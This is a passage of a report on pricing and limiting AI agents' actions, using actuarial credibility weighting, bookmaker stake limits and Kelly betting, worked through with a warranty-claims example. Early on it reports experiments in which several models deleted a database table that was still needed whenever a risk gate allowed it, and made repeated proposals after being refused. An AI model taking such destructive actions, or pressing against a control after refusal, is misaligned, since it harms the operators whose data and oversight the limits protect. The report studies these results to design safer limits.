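| Customer refunds | 5 simulated scenarios | 289 |
| Online shop | 30 published agent transcripts | 576 |
| Airline bookings | 30 published agent transcripts | 1,014 |
| Database maintenance | 360 recorded runs by three models | 6,457 |

The highest figure is 22 times the lowest. Chen attributes the spread to irreversibility, since a deleted database table cannot be recovered without a backup, while a contractual cap limits the damage from refunds. But the reserves depend on Chen's assumptions about losses, and deleting one table requires a reserve of about 6,400 by itself, so the ranking may mostly reflect those assumptions. In one passage, Chen also puts the database figure above 8,000, although the gate had released 55% of the authority at that budget.

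The refund simulation compared the gate with an ordinary fixed cap on each action. An agent with no gate lost $302 on average. It lost $287 under the cap, which released 75% of the authority, and $147 under the gate with a budget of 700, which released 77%. Limiting actions by risk therefore roughly halved the loss compared with the cap, for about the same amount of authority, though in only five invented scenarios. The simulation also penalized wrongly refusing a customer, because otherwise a gate that blocked everything would have scored best.

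In a live test, three models proposed actions on a real database. One task was to retire a table that looked unused but was still needed, and another was to clean up rows marked as out of date. With a budget of 500, the gate prevented the loss in all 30 runs because neither kind of deletion fitted the budget. With a budget of 6,500, the gate allowed the table to be deleted, so whether it was deleted depended on the model. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-mini each deleted it in all five runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in two of five.

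The models also differed in how often they tried again after a refusal. On the table task, GPT-5.4-mini made an average of 2.0 further proposals and GPT-4.1-mini made 1.0. On the rows task, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 1.2 and GPT-4.1-mini averaged 2.4. These averages are rough because each covers only five runs, but they suggest that a limit should account for repeated attempts.

### How the amount of data affects the price

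None of these experiments varied the amount of data behind the prices, so they did not test the effect of evidential support. The gate's upper bound is the estimated toll plus a safety margin. One way to set the margin is conformal calibration, which uses past errors to find a margin that should cover a chosen share of new cases, such as 95%.

*Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Lotan and colleagues, 2025) explains that fewer than 19 past cases can't support an informative 95% bound. With exactly 19, the margin is the largest past error. With only the 12 oven claims, even the largest past error isn't enough, so the bound has to be the largest possible loss.

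A guarantee that covers many actions needs far more data, because Chen divides the permitted chance of failure among them. To keep the overall chance at 5% across 100 actions, each bound may fail only 0.05% of the time, which requires at least 1,999 past cases. The 20,000 appliance claims could support a guarantee over 1,000 actions, but there are too few oven claims to support one for even a single action.

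A theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) implies that even with 19 cases, a 95% bound has up to a 14% chance of covering less than 90% of new cases. The manufacturer could borrow data from the 400 claims on other industrial machines. Bashari and colleagues developed a method for this and found that it helped with as few as 15 real cases. The method lets the user set a minimum coverage, such as 80%, that holds however different the borrowed cases are.

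When the decision is only whether to pay a claim, however, more data may not reduce this kind of bound at all. If a quarter of payments are wrong, a 95% bound on the loss from one payment is the whole payment, for both the appliance and the oven. Evidential support matters if the bound is on the average loss instead, which Chen's definition of the toll also allows.

Suppose the manufacturer lets the agent use up to $205 of its budget on any one payment, and calculates the bound from the upper end of the 95% interval for the share of invalid claims. That upper end is 25.6% for the appliance and 53% for the oven, so the limits are about $800 and $387. This gap is much smaller than the one between $800 and $100 in the original example. It can't widen much, because the chance of an invalid claim can't exceed 100%, so the oven's limit would be $205 even with no oven claims on file.

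Having little data would matter far more if failures were rare. If only 1% of appliance claims were invalid, the same rule would make the appliance limit almost 90 times the limit for a product with no data. This method therefore gives a strong reason to restrict an agent in a new domain when failures are normally rare elsewhere but nobody yet knows whether they are rare there.

All these bounds assume that new cases resemble the past ones. An agent that picks actions with low bounds can break that assumption, and then the ordinary conformal method isn't enough. A company could also submit only easy oven claims for calibration. Chen leaves this problem open but suggests using a separate audit sample that the company doesn't choose.

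### Pricing without loss records

Without loss records, a cautious price can be very high. In Chen's database tests, the average reserve was about 7,131, roughly five times the loss of 1,350 from a destructive action. A company that reserves that much will turn down many harmless actions. Better records would help, but Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, points out that agents leave a thin audit trail and don't behave the same way every time, which makes their losses hard to price.

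*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) describes a way to price insurance before insurers have any settled claims. The method uses recorded behaviour of coding agents, checks the types of loss covered against 10,037 past incidents, and uses public cases to indicate the size of losses in dollars. In one test, it set prices for a type of customer that it hadn't seen. Financial customers were the hardest to price because they had the smallest sample and the most extreme losses, but the method's average error for them was still 68.9% lower than that of a flat price per product. The losses in the test came from constructed scenarios, so the result doesn't show how well the prices would match real claims, and the paper doesn't present them as final rates.

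For oven payments, the manufacturer has a reasonable starting point even with 12 claims, because it can't lose much more on a wrong payment than the amount paid. It has no such figure for the harm from a mistaken promise to thousands of customers or a deleted photograph. It would do better to require a person's approval for all actions of these kinds than to rely on a made-up estimate of the harm.

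## Credibility weighting: how actuaries treat thin data

The oven's estimate of 25% comes from its own 12 claims. An actuary would probably adjust it. Insurers often have to price groups with little data, and for more than a century they have done so by mixing each group's own figure with a broader one.

Mahler and Dean (2001), in *Credibility*, give the example of a driver who had three accidents in five years, or 0.6 a year, in a population that averages 0.2. A price based on 0.6 would probably be too high, because even careful drivers have unlucky years. A price based on 0.2 would ignore the driver's record. Actuaries choose a figure in between:

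estimate = Z × own figure + (1 − Z) × broader average

Z is the *credibility factor*, a weight from 0 to 1. If Z is 0.25, the driver's estimate is 0.3 accidents a year. Venter's *Credibility* traces the two classical ways to choose Z to papers from 1914 and 1918, both about pricing insurance for workplace injuries.

### How much data deserves full weight

The older method, *limited fluctuation credibility*, starts by asking how many claims a group needs before its own figure can stand alone.

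Suppose a group produces n claims in an average year. If the claims arrive independently and at a steady rate, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution with a standard deviation of √n. For large n, the count is within 1.645√n of its average about 90% of the time. An actuary who wants a 90% chance of being within 5% of the average therefore needs 1.645√n to be at most 0.05n, which means n must be at least (1.645/0.05)², or about 1,082. Groups with at least that many claims get a Z of 1.

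The theory doesn't determine the 90% or the 5%. Mahler and Dean accept that these choices are somewhat arbitrary, and note that some may be decades old. To be within 1% instead of 5%, the actuary would need 27,055 claims.

The manufacturer is counting invalid claims among a known number of claims, and such a count varies less than a Poisson count. The correction multiplies the standard by the count's variance divided by its average, which is 0.75 when a quarter of claims are invalid. The manufacturer would then need 812 invalid claims, or about 3,250 claims in total, and the appliance has far more than that.

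Estimating total claim costs takes more data than estimating the number of claims, because the size of each claim also varies. If the standard deviation of claim sizes is twice their average, the number of claims needed for full credibility rises from 1,082 to 5,410. Actuaries often cap large losses in their data to reduce this variation. A limit on the agent's payments would have a similar effect. If the limit made the standard deviation equal to the average, about 2,160 claims would be enough.

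When a group has fewer claims than the standard requires, Z is the square root of the fraction it has, because the standard deviation of a group's average is proportional to 1/√n. With a quarter of the required claims, the average fluctuates twice as much as the actuary wants, and multiplying it by ½ halves the fluctuation to the desired level. The oven has 3 of the required 812 invalid claims, so its Z is √(3/812), or about 0.06.

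Philbrick's *An Examination of Credibility Concepts* makes two criticisms of this method. When a group is too small to meet the standard for full weight, the actuary gives it partial weight and gives the rest to the broader average, without checking whether the combined estimate is good enough. Once the group meets the standard, the actuary drops the broader average entirely, although keeping some weight on it would still improve the estimate.

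### Variation within and between groups

The other method, *Bühlmann credibility*, chooses the Z that makes the average squared error of the estimate as small as possible.

Philbrick explains credibility weighting with four people who shoot at a target, each aiming at a different spot. One of them, chosen at random, fires, and an observer who doesn't know who fired has to guess where that person's next shot will land. Before the first shot, the best guess is the average of the four aiming points. Afterwards, the observer should move the guess towards the hole. The guess should move a long way if the four are accurate, or if their aiming points are far apart, because one hole then reveals a lot about who fired. If all four aim at the same spot, the guess shouldn't move at all.

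The formula is Z = n/(n + k), where n is the number of observations and k is the variance within groups divided by the variance between them. For warranty claims, the variance within a group is the chance variation that makes a rate based on 12 claims unreliable. The variance between groups measures how much the true rates vary from product to product. When n equals k, the group's own figure gets half the weight.

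Dean (2005), in *Topics in Credibility Theory*, derives this by treating the group's own figure and the broader average as two estimates of the group's true rate. If W is the variance within groups and B is the variance between them, the group's own figure has an error variance of W/n and the broader average has one of B. A standard way to combine two estimates is to weight each by one over its variance, which gives weights of n/W and 1/B. The group's own figure then gets (n/W)/(n/W + 1/B) of the total weight, which simplifies to n/(n + W/B).

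If all products had the same true rate, B would be zero, and so would Z. Any difference between the oven's figure and the broader average would be due to chance, and the manufacturer should ignore it even after a thousand oven claims.

Bühlmann's original model treats each observation as covering the same amount of exposure, but exposure often varies. A haulage company may insure 9 vehicles in one year and 15 a few years later. The *Bühlmann–Straub* model, from 1970, assumes that the variance of a year's average is inversely proportional to that year's exposure. Each year is then weighted by its exposure, and Z becomes m/(m + k), where m is the total exposure.

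Suppose one of two oven claims was invalid last year and two of ten were invalid this year. The yearly rates are 50% and 20%, and their simple average is 35%. Weighting each year by its number of claims gives 25%, and m is 12.

### The two warranty lines

The original example assumed a broader average of 25%, so blending made no difference. Suppose instead that the manufacturer sells many products, its company-wide rate of invalid claims is 10%, and k is 100.

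The company-wide rate can't be a simple average over all claims, because the appliance's 20,000 claims would dominate it. Dean's textbook chapter, *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, instead weights each group's rate by its Z, so a product with 20,000 claims counts only slightly more than one with 2,000.

| | Kitchen appliance | Industrial oven |
|---|---|---|
| Past claims | 20,000 | 12 |
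| Own rate of invalid claims | 25% | 25% |
| Z | 20,000/20,100 = 0.995 | 12/112 = 0.107 |
| Blended estimate | 24.9% | 11.6% |

The manufacturer would get the same estimates by adding 100 imaginary claims to each file, 10 of them invalid. For the oven, that makes 13 invalid claims out of 112. For yes-or-no outcomes like these, the credibility estimate exactly matches a Bayesian estimate with a suitable prior. In other cases, it is the best straight-line approximation to one. Mahler and Dean illustrate the difference with a box of four-, six- and eight-sided dice. If a die drawn from the box shows an 8, it must have eight sides, so its average roll is 4.5, but the credibility estimate for its next roll is only 3.87.

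If the 12 oven claims count as only three, as they did after the earlier discounts for age and shared restaurants, Z falls to 0.03 and the estimate falls to 10.4%.

A k of 100 is also hard to reconcile with the appliance's record. With an average rate of 10%, it implies a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points between products' true rates. The appliance's rate is 15 points above the average, and 20,000 claims are enough to estimate that rate precisely. The manufacturer should suspect that its products differ more than it assumed. If the standard deviation were 10 points, k would be 8, the oven's Z would be 0.6, and its estimate would be 19%.

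Mahler and Dean say that knowing k within a factor of two is usually enough. That holds here, since the oven's estimate falls only from 12.9% to 10.8% when k rises from 50 to 200. But an error as large as the difference between 8 and 100 matters a lot.

### Why a better estimate can raise the limit

With k at 100, the oven looks safer than the appliance. Under the expected-cost rule from earlier, the agent could risk about $160 on an appliance claim without a $40 review, and about $345 on an oven claim. The manufacturer has hardly any evidence about the oven, and correcting for that has more than doubled the amount the agent may risk on it.

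The correction can also raise an estimate. If all 12 oven claims had been valid, the oven's own rate would be 0%, and the blended estimate would be 8.9%. Credibility weighting therefore protects well against reading too much into a short clean record. It moves an unusual rate towards the average, which makes the agent more careful only if the rate was below average.

The oven claims provide little support for the new estimate either. In the Bayesian version of the calculation, the standard deviation of belief about the oven's rate is about 3 points before the manufacturer sees any oven claims and still about 3 points after it sees 12. Nearly all the apparent precision comes from the assumption that the oven resembles the company's other products.

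Z was chosen to reduce errors in an estimate, so multiplying the limit by Z to make the agent more cautious needs a separate argument. With a full limit of $800, the appliance would get $796 and the oven $86, close to the $800 and $100 in the original example. An argument for setting the size of an action this way exists for one kind of bet, but it requires assumptions about the bet that aren't part of credibility theory.

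Used as a general rule, the multiplier can give poor limits. If every product had the same true rate, Z would be zero and the agent could pay nothing, even though the manufacturer would know the oven's rate very well from its other products. If products differed widely and k were 8, the oven's limit would rise from $86 to $480, even though the oven's record was the same and the manufacturer had learned only that its other products were a worse guide to the oven's rate.

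Philbrick gives an example of the same effect. He calculates that a single observation from a class of four risks, whose average costs range from 0.67 to 4, has a credibility of 8%. When he replaces three of the risks with ones whose average costs are 10, 20 and 30, leaving the chance variation unchanged, the credibility rises to 88%. It rises because the class average has become a poor guide to any one member. Philbrick describes credibility as relative and confidence, the likelihood that a figure is close to the truth, as absolute. A limit on an agent's actions seems to need an absolute measure.

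Actuaries often guard against extreme results by adding a cap as a separate step from credibility weighting. In an exercise by Mahler and Dean, a crop-dusting company with a payroll of $300,000 has one claim for $4 million. The normal expected loss is $20 per $100 of payroll. Credibility weighting alone raises the estimate to about $583. If the actuary first caps the claim at $200,000 and adjusts for the cap, the estimate is about $47.

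### The same data can deserve different weights

Venter warns that the phrase "the credibility of the data" is misleading, because the right weight also depends on how someone will use the data and what they will weigh it against.

Mahler and Dean give an example of a policyholder with three claims in four years, totaling $450. This short record has three different credibility factors. The factor, Z, is 36% for estimating how often the policyholder will claim, 38% for estimating the average size of a claim, and only 4.6% for estimating the total cost per year. The last is so low mainly because yearly costs vary a great deal by chance, while the different types of policyholder in the example have similar average costs.

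The warranty agent's record could be just as uneven. Twelve claims might deserve some weight in estimating how often oven claims are invalid, but almost none in estimating how much the manufacturer will lose on ovens next year. A single "credibility score" for the oven line, reused for every decision, would hide this difference.

The weight that thin data deserves depends as much on what it is compared with as on how the estimate will be used. If a trade association published a reliable rate for industrial ovens, the manufacturer's 12 claims would add little to it. The claims would deserve more weight if the alternative were an average that also covers toasters and lawnmowers. Philbrick points out that low credibility for an individual record can be good news, since it may mean that the insurer has grouped similar risks together.

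### Choosing the broader average

Actuaries call the broader figure the *complement of credibility*. For the oven, it gets almost 90% of the weight, so choosing it is a larger decision than anything the manufacturer does with the 12 claims. With k held at 100, three possible averages give these results:

| Broader average | Its rate | Oven estimate | Largest loss to risk without a $40 review |
|---|---|---|---|
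| All products | 10% | 11.6% | $345 |
| Industrial machines | 15% | 16.1% | $249 |
| Kitchen appliance | 25% | 25% | $160 |

In practice k would change too, because industrial machines may resemble each other more than the company's products do in general, which is another instance of the reference class problem.

Boor (1996), in *The Complement of Credibility*, gives six criteria for choosing this figure. It should be accurate, unbiased, available, easy to compute, logically related to the group, and statistically independent of the group's own data. Independence is easy to overlook. If the average for industrial machines includes the oven claims, an unlucky run of oven claims raises both that average and the ovens' own figure, and the errors compound. The manufacturer can avoid this by leaving the ovens out of the average.

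Often every source of data that could supplement a thin record has a flaw. Mahler and Dean imagine a baseball pitcher who gets three hits in his first four attempts. To forecast his season, they suggest combining that record with his high-school batting average, the average of his team's pitchers, or the average of all pitchers in the league. He earned his high-school average against weaker opponents, and the other two averages describe pitchers as a group rather than him in particular.

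An insurer can also fall back on the rate it already charges, updated for trends such as inflation. Boor (2004), in *Errata for "The Complement of Credibility"*, considers this less desirable than several alternatives but sometimes the only option available. A manufacturer with a new type of oven may have no existing rate to update.

If no product is truly similar, an actuary using the formula should assume a large variance between groups, which lowers k and puts more weight on the oven's own claims. With k at 8, the blend is 60% oven data and 40% company average. This may be the best way to combine two poor figures, but the resulting estimate of 19% still has a standard deviation of almost 9 points.

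The manufacturer could try to calculate k from its records instead, but this needs several groups and can fail when there is little data. The usual method measures how much the groups' averages differ and subtracts the difference that chance would produce. In an exercise in *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, one policyholder has 3, 0 and 0 claims in three years, and another has 3, 0 and 3. The estimated variance between them is −0.5, but a variance cannot be negative, so the method gives no usable k.

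An insurer that wants a customer has to quote a price, however poor the data. The manufacturer can instead send an oven claim to a handler for $40.

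## Stake limits: how bookmakers treat thin markets

Bookmakers, like insurers, often have to quote a price with little data behind it. They protect themselves partly by limiting how much anyone can bet at that price. Stake limits are closer to the proposal for AI agents than credibility weighting is, because a bookmaker can change the limit without changing the estimate.

A *fixed-odds* bookmaker promises a set payout when it accepts a bet. Decimal odds of 1.90 mean a winning $1 bet returns $1.90, including the $1 stake. If the bookmaker has misjudged the chances, it still has to pay at the odds it offered.

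### How a wrong price loses money

Suppose a bookmaker thinks that two tennis players are evenly matched and offers odds of 1.90 on each. If that's right, a $1 bet returns 95 cents on average, and the bookmaker keeps 5 cents. But suppose one player, Anna, has a 60% chance of winning because her opponent is hiding an injury. A $1 bet on Anna now returns 0.6 × $1.90 = $1.14 on average, so the bookmaker loses 14 cents. A $1 bet on her opponent returns only 76 cents on average, so the bookmaker gains 24 cents.

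If bettors split their money evenly between the players, the bookmaker still keeps an average of 5 cents per dollar, as it would if the price were right. The mistake becomes expensive only when people who know about the injury bet on Anna. This is *adverse selection*, the tendency of better-informed parties to deal with you mainly when your estimate is wrong in their favour.

Suppose ordinary bettors stake $5,000 on each player, which gives the bookmaker an expected profit of $500. If an informed bettor adds $2,000 on Anna, that bet costs the bookmaker $280 on average, leaving an expected profit of $220. If the informed bettor adds $20,000 instead, the expected cost rises to $2,800, and the bookmaker expects to lose $2,300 overall. The expected loss on the informed bet is the stake multiplied by (1.90p − 1), where p is Anna's true chance of winning, so it grows with both the stake and the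 bookmaker's error. If p were 55%, the $20,000 bet would cost only $900 on average.

In a Q&A with the Las Vegas Review-Journal, Chris Bennett, sportsbook director at Circa Sports in Las Vegas, said that a bookmaker plays defence because it has to offer both sides of every game, while a bettor can wait for one good opportunity. Circa's owner, Derek Stevens, told InGame that it was unrealistic to expect his staff of about 40 to outsmart hundreds or even thousands of people studying every detail.

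A bookmaker doesn't know which of its prices are wrong, but it may know how large its errors typically are. Suppose it estimates each player's chance from past matches of the same kind, and half of those matches went each way. An informed bettor knows the true chance and bets only when that is profitable. If the errors follow a bell curve, the bookmaker's losses depend heavily on the number of past matches:

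| Past matches | Standard error of the 50% estimate | Average loss per $100 of limit | Limit at which the average loss is $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1 point | half a cent | about $10 million |
| 100 | 5 points | $3.61 | about $13,900 |
| 25 | 10 points | $10.68 | about $4,700 |

The estimate is 50% and the odds are 1.90 in every row, so the expected-cost rule from the start of the report would treat all three cases alike. The rule fails here because the bets aren't a random sample. Real bettors rarely know the true chance exactly, so the losses shown per informed bettor are probably overestimates, but more than one informed bettor may turn up.

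### Why a wider margin isn't enough

The bookmaker could offer worse odds instead of limiting stakes. To avoid losing money on Anna if her chance of winning is 60%, it could offer odds of at most 1.67. If it offered those odds on both players and they really were evenly matched, ordinary bettors would lose an average of 17 cents per dollar instead of 5, and many would go elsewhere.

Bookmakers measure their margin by the *overround*, the amount by which the inverse odds on all outcomes sum to more than 100%. In a two-player match, odds of 1.90 on each player give an overround of 5.3%, and odds of 1.67 give 20%. Whelan (2023), in *How Does Inside Information Affect Sports Betting Odds?*, found average overrounds of 6.9% across 84,230 soccer matches and 5.8% across 58,112 tennis matches.

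Whelan also models a bookmaker with no competitors who takes bets from ordinary bettors, who disagree about the chances and bet only if the odds look good to them, and from insiders, who know the result and bet at any odds. Worse odds therefore drive away the ordinary bettors who pay for the insiders' winnings, and Whelan finds that the market collapses once insiders exceed a fairly low share.

Suppose a match is even, the bookmaker's costs are 2% of stakes, and ordinary bettors' estimates are spread evenly up to 6 percentage points either side of the true probability. Whelan's formulas then give odds of 1.87 with no insiders. If insiders hold more than about 2% of the money available for betting, the bookmaker does better to close the market. The most profitable odds at that threshold are still 1.87 to two decimal places, so changing the price does almost nothing to help.

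The model has no stake limits. A limit would help if insiders wanted to bet much more than everyone else, because it would cut their share of the money without making the odds worse for ordinary bettors. Most people bet small amounts. The average bet on Betfair, an exchange where customers bet against each other, was about £13 in 2024, according to *Agreeing to Disagree* (Whelan, 2025). A $2,000 limit would affect very few such bets.

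### How limits rise before a game

Most bookmakers don't publish their limits, so the best evidence comes from a few that do. Pinnacle's *What is the limit for NFL circled games* gives the online bookmaker's normal limits for American professional football:

| Type of bet | Initial limit | Limit on the day of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Point spread (the winning margin) | $5,000 | $30,000 |
| Money line (the winner) | $1,000 | $10,000 |
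| Total points scored | $1,000 | $5,000 |

Pinnacle allows larger bets on selected games, and the initial limit on the point spread depends on the game and on injuries. A bookmaker takes smaller bets than usual on a "circled" game, often because it doesn't yet know whether an important player will be fit.

Circa Sports' *How Lines Are Set* likewise explains that limits are usually lower when a bookmaker first posts a price. A bookmaker may want to post first to get early information from professional bettors, or for the publicity. In 2020, Circa was the first to post prices on college football each week, with limits of $2,000 on the point spread and $1,000 on total points. Matthew Metcalf, then its sportsbook director, said in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Biggest line moves on Circa's college football openers* that 99% of the money bet on these opening prices came from "sharp" (skilled)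 bettors.

Metcalf also described making Brigham Young a 29-point favourite over Texas–San Antonio and seeing the betting move the spread to 34 within a day. He said this was mostly because he hadn't known that the Texas–San Antonio quarterback was injured. The low limit meant that each bettor who did know could win at most about $2,000 per bet from his mistake.

Limits also tend to be lower on smaller events. In SBC News' *Marco Blume*, Pinnacle's head of sportsbook put the standard limit for an English Premier League match at $30,000, compared with $1 million for the 2014 World Cup final. Pinnacle was about to accept bets of up to $100,000 on the final of a major video-game tournament, near the top of its range for such contests. Blume noted that bettors on video games could often learn about a line-up change from a player's Twitter feed before the market reflected it.

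Bookmakers also set limits for reasons other than evidence. Blume said that Pinnacle chose $100,000 partly to signal the tournament's importance and partly because it was a round number. Large events also attract more money from ordinary bettors, which can cover larger losses to informed ones. In Vixio's *Massachusetts Regulators Question Wager Limits Imposed By Sportsbooks*, Andrew Steffen, an official at the Massachusetts gambling regulator, said that limits help protect the integrity of sporting events, presumably because a low limit makes it less profitable to bribe a player.

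Bookmakers raise their limits as a game approaches, which fits the idea that they risk more as they learn more. However, none of these statements separates that effect from the effect of having more customers, and none gives a formula.

### Buying information with small bets

If the bookmaker in the tennis example accepts a $2,000 bet on Anna, it loses $280 on average but gets a hint that its price is wrong. If it then corrects the price before accepting $20,000 bets, it avoids an average loss of $2,800 on each one.

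In the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Meeting Minutes 9.11.24 OPEN* (2024), Joe Brennan of Prime Sports said that his company accepts bets from skilled customers whom other bookmakers restrict, and uses those bets to adjust its prices. Cory Fox of FanDuel said that his company gets information even from customers with reduced limits, because it still accepts their smaller bets.

Learning from bets is harder when bettors know that the bookmaker is learning. *Dynamic Learning and Market Making in Spread Betting Markets with Informed Bettors* (Birge, Feng and colleagues, 2018) models a bookmaker who knows that the right point spread is one of two numbers and has to work out which from a series of equal-sized bets. Ordinary bettors have noisy opinions that are right on average. One informed bettor knows the right number and can bet as often as he likes, and the bookmaker can't tell his bets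 from anyone else's.

When all the bettors are ordinary, a bookmaker that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule finds the right spread quickly. Its total loss from not knowing the spread initially stays below a fixed amount, however many bets it takes. But an informed bettor can ruin this method by bluffing, sometimes betting on the wrong side to mislead the bookmaker.

Suppose the right spread is either 3 or 10 points, and results vary around it with a standard deviation of 7. The right spread is actually 10, but the informed bettor has pushed the posted spread down to almost 3 by betting heavily on the underdog. The favourite now has an 84% chance of beating the posted spread. With only ordinary bettors, the bookmaker would expect 84% of bets to be on the favourite if the right spread were 10, and 50% if it were 3.

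The informed bettor then puts 60 of every 100 bets on the favourite and 40 on the underdog. Because 60% is closer to 50% than to 84%, the bookmaker becomes more convinced that the right spread is 3. The informed bettor makes about 14 units per 100 one-unit bets, before commission. Birge and colleagues prove that when the commission is low enough, the bookmaker's losses under this kind of method grow in proportion to the number of bets.

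Their solution is to set the spread by how many more bets have come in on one side than on the other, and to move it slowly. Sixty bets against 40 would push the spread up towards 10, so the informed bettor can't keep it wrong while making more good bets than bad ones. If each bet moves the spread only slightly, he also can't cover the commission by pushing it down and betting on the way back up. The bookmaker's loss still grows, but only with the logarithm of the number of bets, so going from a thousand bets to a million would roughly double it.

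This model shows that small bets can mislead a bookmaker who takes them at face value. A customer could similarly mislead an agent by making several honest small claims before a large false one. Every bet in the model is one unit, so the model doesn't show how large a stake limit should be or when to raise it.

In the model, the price can also change after every bet. If it can't, a limit on each bet gives much less protection. Bennett said that when Circa posts a price, it wants to take a bet on it, but not 100 at once. At $2,000 each, those would add up to $200,000 at a price that might be wrong. On an exchange, each price has its own limit. Whelan's 2025 paper gives the example of a soccer match between Germany and Italy on which customers had already bet £70,807. Only £135 was available on Italy at the best odds of 4.3, and anyone betting more would have had to accept 4.2.

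### Limits on customers

Many bookmakers also limit particular customers. Jeff Edelstein, a betting writer, told the Massachusetts regulator that FanDuel showed one limit for a bet before he logged in and a different one afterwards. The first limit applied to the market and the second to his account.

The fullest data on account limits come from Britain. *Commercial restrictions by betting operators in the UK* (Rhodes, 2025) describes figures that the Gambling Commission, the British regulator, collected from some of the largest online bookmakers. Of 14,923,840 active accounts, 4.31% had some kind of commercial restriction, and 2.68% had a reduced maximum stake. About 59% of the accounts with reduced stakes were limited to less than a tenth of the normal maximum.

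These restrictions seem to depend mostly on how skilled or profitable a customer is. About 47% of restricted accounts had made a lifetime profit, compared with 25% of all active accounts. Just over half of the restricted accounts had lost money, but skilled bettors can be unlucky, and bookmakers can identify skill before a bettor makes a profit. In Massachusetts, bookmakers had limited an average of 0.64% of accounts. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025) reports that customers who consistently got better odds than the final pre-event odds were more likely to have lower limits.

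Account limits are therefore weak support for scaling an agent's limit to its evidence, and they can even work the opposite way. A Bally's representative said in the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Meeting Minutes 5.21.24 OPEN* (2024) that the company treats every new customer the same and sets no individual limit when someone opens an account. Customers therefore get the standard limit when the bookmaker knows least about them. The bookmaker may lower a customer's limit once it has enough data to conclude that the customer is skilled.

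Some bookmakers limit informed bettors' accounts instead of learning from their bets. Grant, Oikonomidis and colleagues, in *New Entry, Strategic Diversity and Efficiency in Soccer Betting Markets*, distinguish "position-takers", which restrict informed customers and rarely change their odds, from "book-balancers", which accept nearly everyone and change their odds often. They checked the odds at one bookmaker of each type nine times in the 24 hours before each of 2,132 soccer matches. The odds at SBOBet, a book-balancer, had changed since the previous check 77% of the time, compared with 12.4% at Ladbrokes, a position-taker.

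The manufacturer could copy the position-takers by restricting customers who often make suspicious claims. That might reduce fraud, but it wouldn't help decide how much the agent should pay on an oven claim from a customer it has never dealt with.

### When an AI agent is in the bookmaker's position

The betting analogy works well for an agent when other people, such as refund seekers, choose whether to deal with it and know things that it doesn't. If the warranty agent approves any oven claim that comes with a photograph of burnt wiring, this makes little difference to honest customers, but anyone who discovers this rule can keep sending such photographs.

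If another 12 oven claims arrive that all exploit the photograph rule, the share of invalid claims rises from 25% to 62.5%. The 25% estimate may have been accurate for the old claims, but the rule changed which claims came in. Paying the 12 false claims would cost up to $1,200 with a limit of $100 per claim, and up to $9,600 with a limit of $800. Twelve more false claims on the kitchen appliance would cost as much each, but the manufacturer has had 20,000 chances to learn what false appliance claims look like.

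An agent that trades is even more like a bookmaker. If the manufacturer's agent offers $2,000 for any used oven of a certain age, owners of ovens worth $1,000 will be keen to sell, and owners of ovens worth $3,000 will keep them. The manufacturer could let it buy two ovens and have someone inspect them before it buys more. (An agent that places bets of its own also has to decide how much to stake, for which the Kelly rule is a well-known formula, but that is a different problem from limiting what others can win from it.)

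The manufacturer can't learn from small refunds as easily as a bookmaker can from small bets. Bets come in on both sides, so a rush towards one side can reveal a wrong price before the match starts. Warranty customers all want to be paid, and once the agent pays a false claim, it looks the same in the log as a valid one until somebody checks it. A low limit makes mistakes cheaper, but the manufacturer will learn from them only if it audits some of the payments. The manufacturer also can't turn down a valid claim the way a bookmaker can turn down a bet. It can only send the claim to a handler, which makes the customer wait.

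The analogy is much weaker when nobody benefits from the agent's errors. Suppose another agent forecasts how many oven door seals the manufacturer should keep in stock. With only 12 past orders, it will often be wrong, and both shortages and surplus stock cost money. But ovens don't wear out faster because the agent ordered too few seals. The manufacturer may still want to limit the size of these orders, but adverse selection by customers isn't a reason to do so.

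An agent can still select for its own errors. If it compares fifty suppliers of door seals and chooses the one with the lowest estimated failure rate, that estimate will tend to be too low. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. The danger is greatest with suppliers that have filled only a few orders.

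## Whether the amount of evidence should matter beyond the estimate

A bookmaker limits bets on a price based on little evidence because better-informed bettors may find an error in it. Many of an agent's actions have no such opponent, and decision theory offers an argument that the limit on those actions shouldn't depend on the amount of evidence.

### The case against an evidence limit

Suppose a customer claims $120 for an oven part. The agent has a sound prior, one that fairly represents what was known before any claims came in, and its posterior average for the rate of invalid claims is 25%. The true rate might be 10% or 45%. If the true rate is r, paying the claim loses $120 × r on average. Averaging over all the rates the agent considers possible gives an expected loss of $120 × 25%, or $30. The spread of the posterior does not affect this result, so a $120 appliance claim with the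 same posterior average but a different spread also has an expected loss of $30.

A handler's review costs $40, so the agent should pay the claim. If the manufacturer has limited the agent to $100 on ovens, the claim goes to the handler instead, which costs $10 more than necessary. Claims above $160 would go to the handler even without the limit. Adding an evidence limit to a sound estimate therefore either changes nothing or leads to a worse choice.

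Fear of large losses doesn't justify a lower limit for ovens. The manufacturer might consider a $5,000 loss far more than fifty times as bad as a $100 loss. But the expected harm from one payment is still the chance that the payment is wrong multiplied by the harm if it is, and only the average rate affects that chance. A cautious manufacturer should set lower limits than a relaxed one, but it should lower them equally for both products. The calculation leaves out what the agent learns by acting, and that learning is a reason to do more with ovens.

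### Repeated bets

The argument might seem to fail when an agent acts many times with limited funds, because a few oversized mistakes could leave it too poor to recover. The usual rule for this situation is the *Kelly stake* (John Kelly, 1956), the fraction of wealth to bet for the fastest long-run growth. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gives it as (rp − (1 − p))/r for a bet that wins r dollars per dollar staked with probability p. At even odds, r is 1 and the stake is 2p − 1, so a bettor with a 60% chance of winning should stake 20% of their wealth.

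At that stake, wealth grows by about 2.0% per bet in the long run. Staking 10% gives growth of 1.5%. Staking 40% makes wealth shrink by about 0.2% per bet, even though every bet is favourable.

The Kelly stake maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. At even odds, staking a fraction f of wealth changes this expectation by p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f), where p is the probability of winning. This change is linear in p, just like the expected loss on a warranty claim. Sid Browne and Ward Whitt, in *Portfolio Choice and the Bayesian Kelly Criterion* (1996), studied a bettor who learns about an unknown p from each result. They found that if the bettor values wealth by its logarithm, the best stake is a linear function of the posterior mean. Two such bettors with the same posterior mean should therefore stake the same fraction, even if one has seen ten results and the other ten thousand.

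### When the stake is proportional to Z

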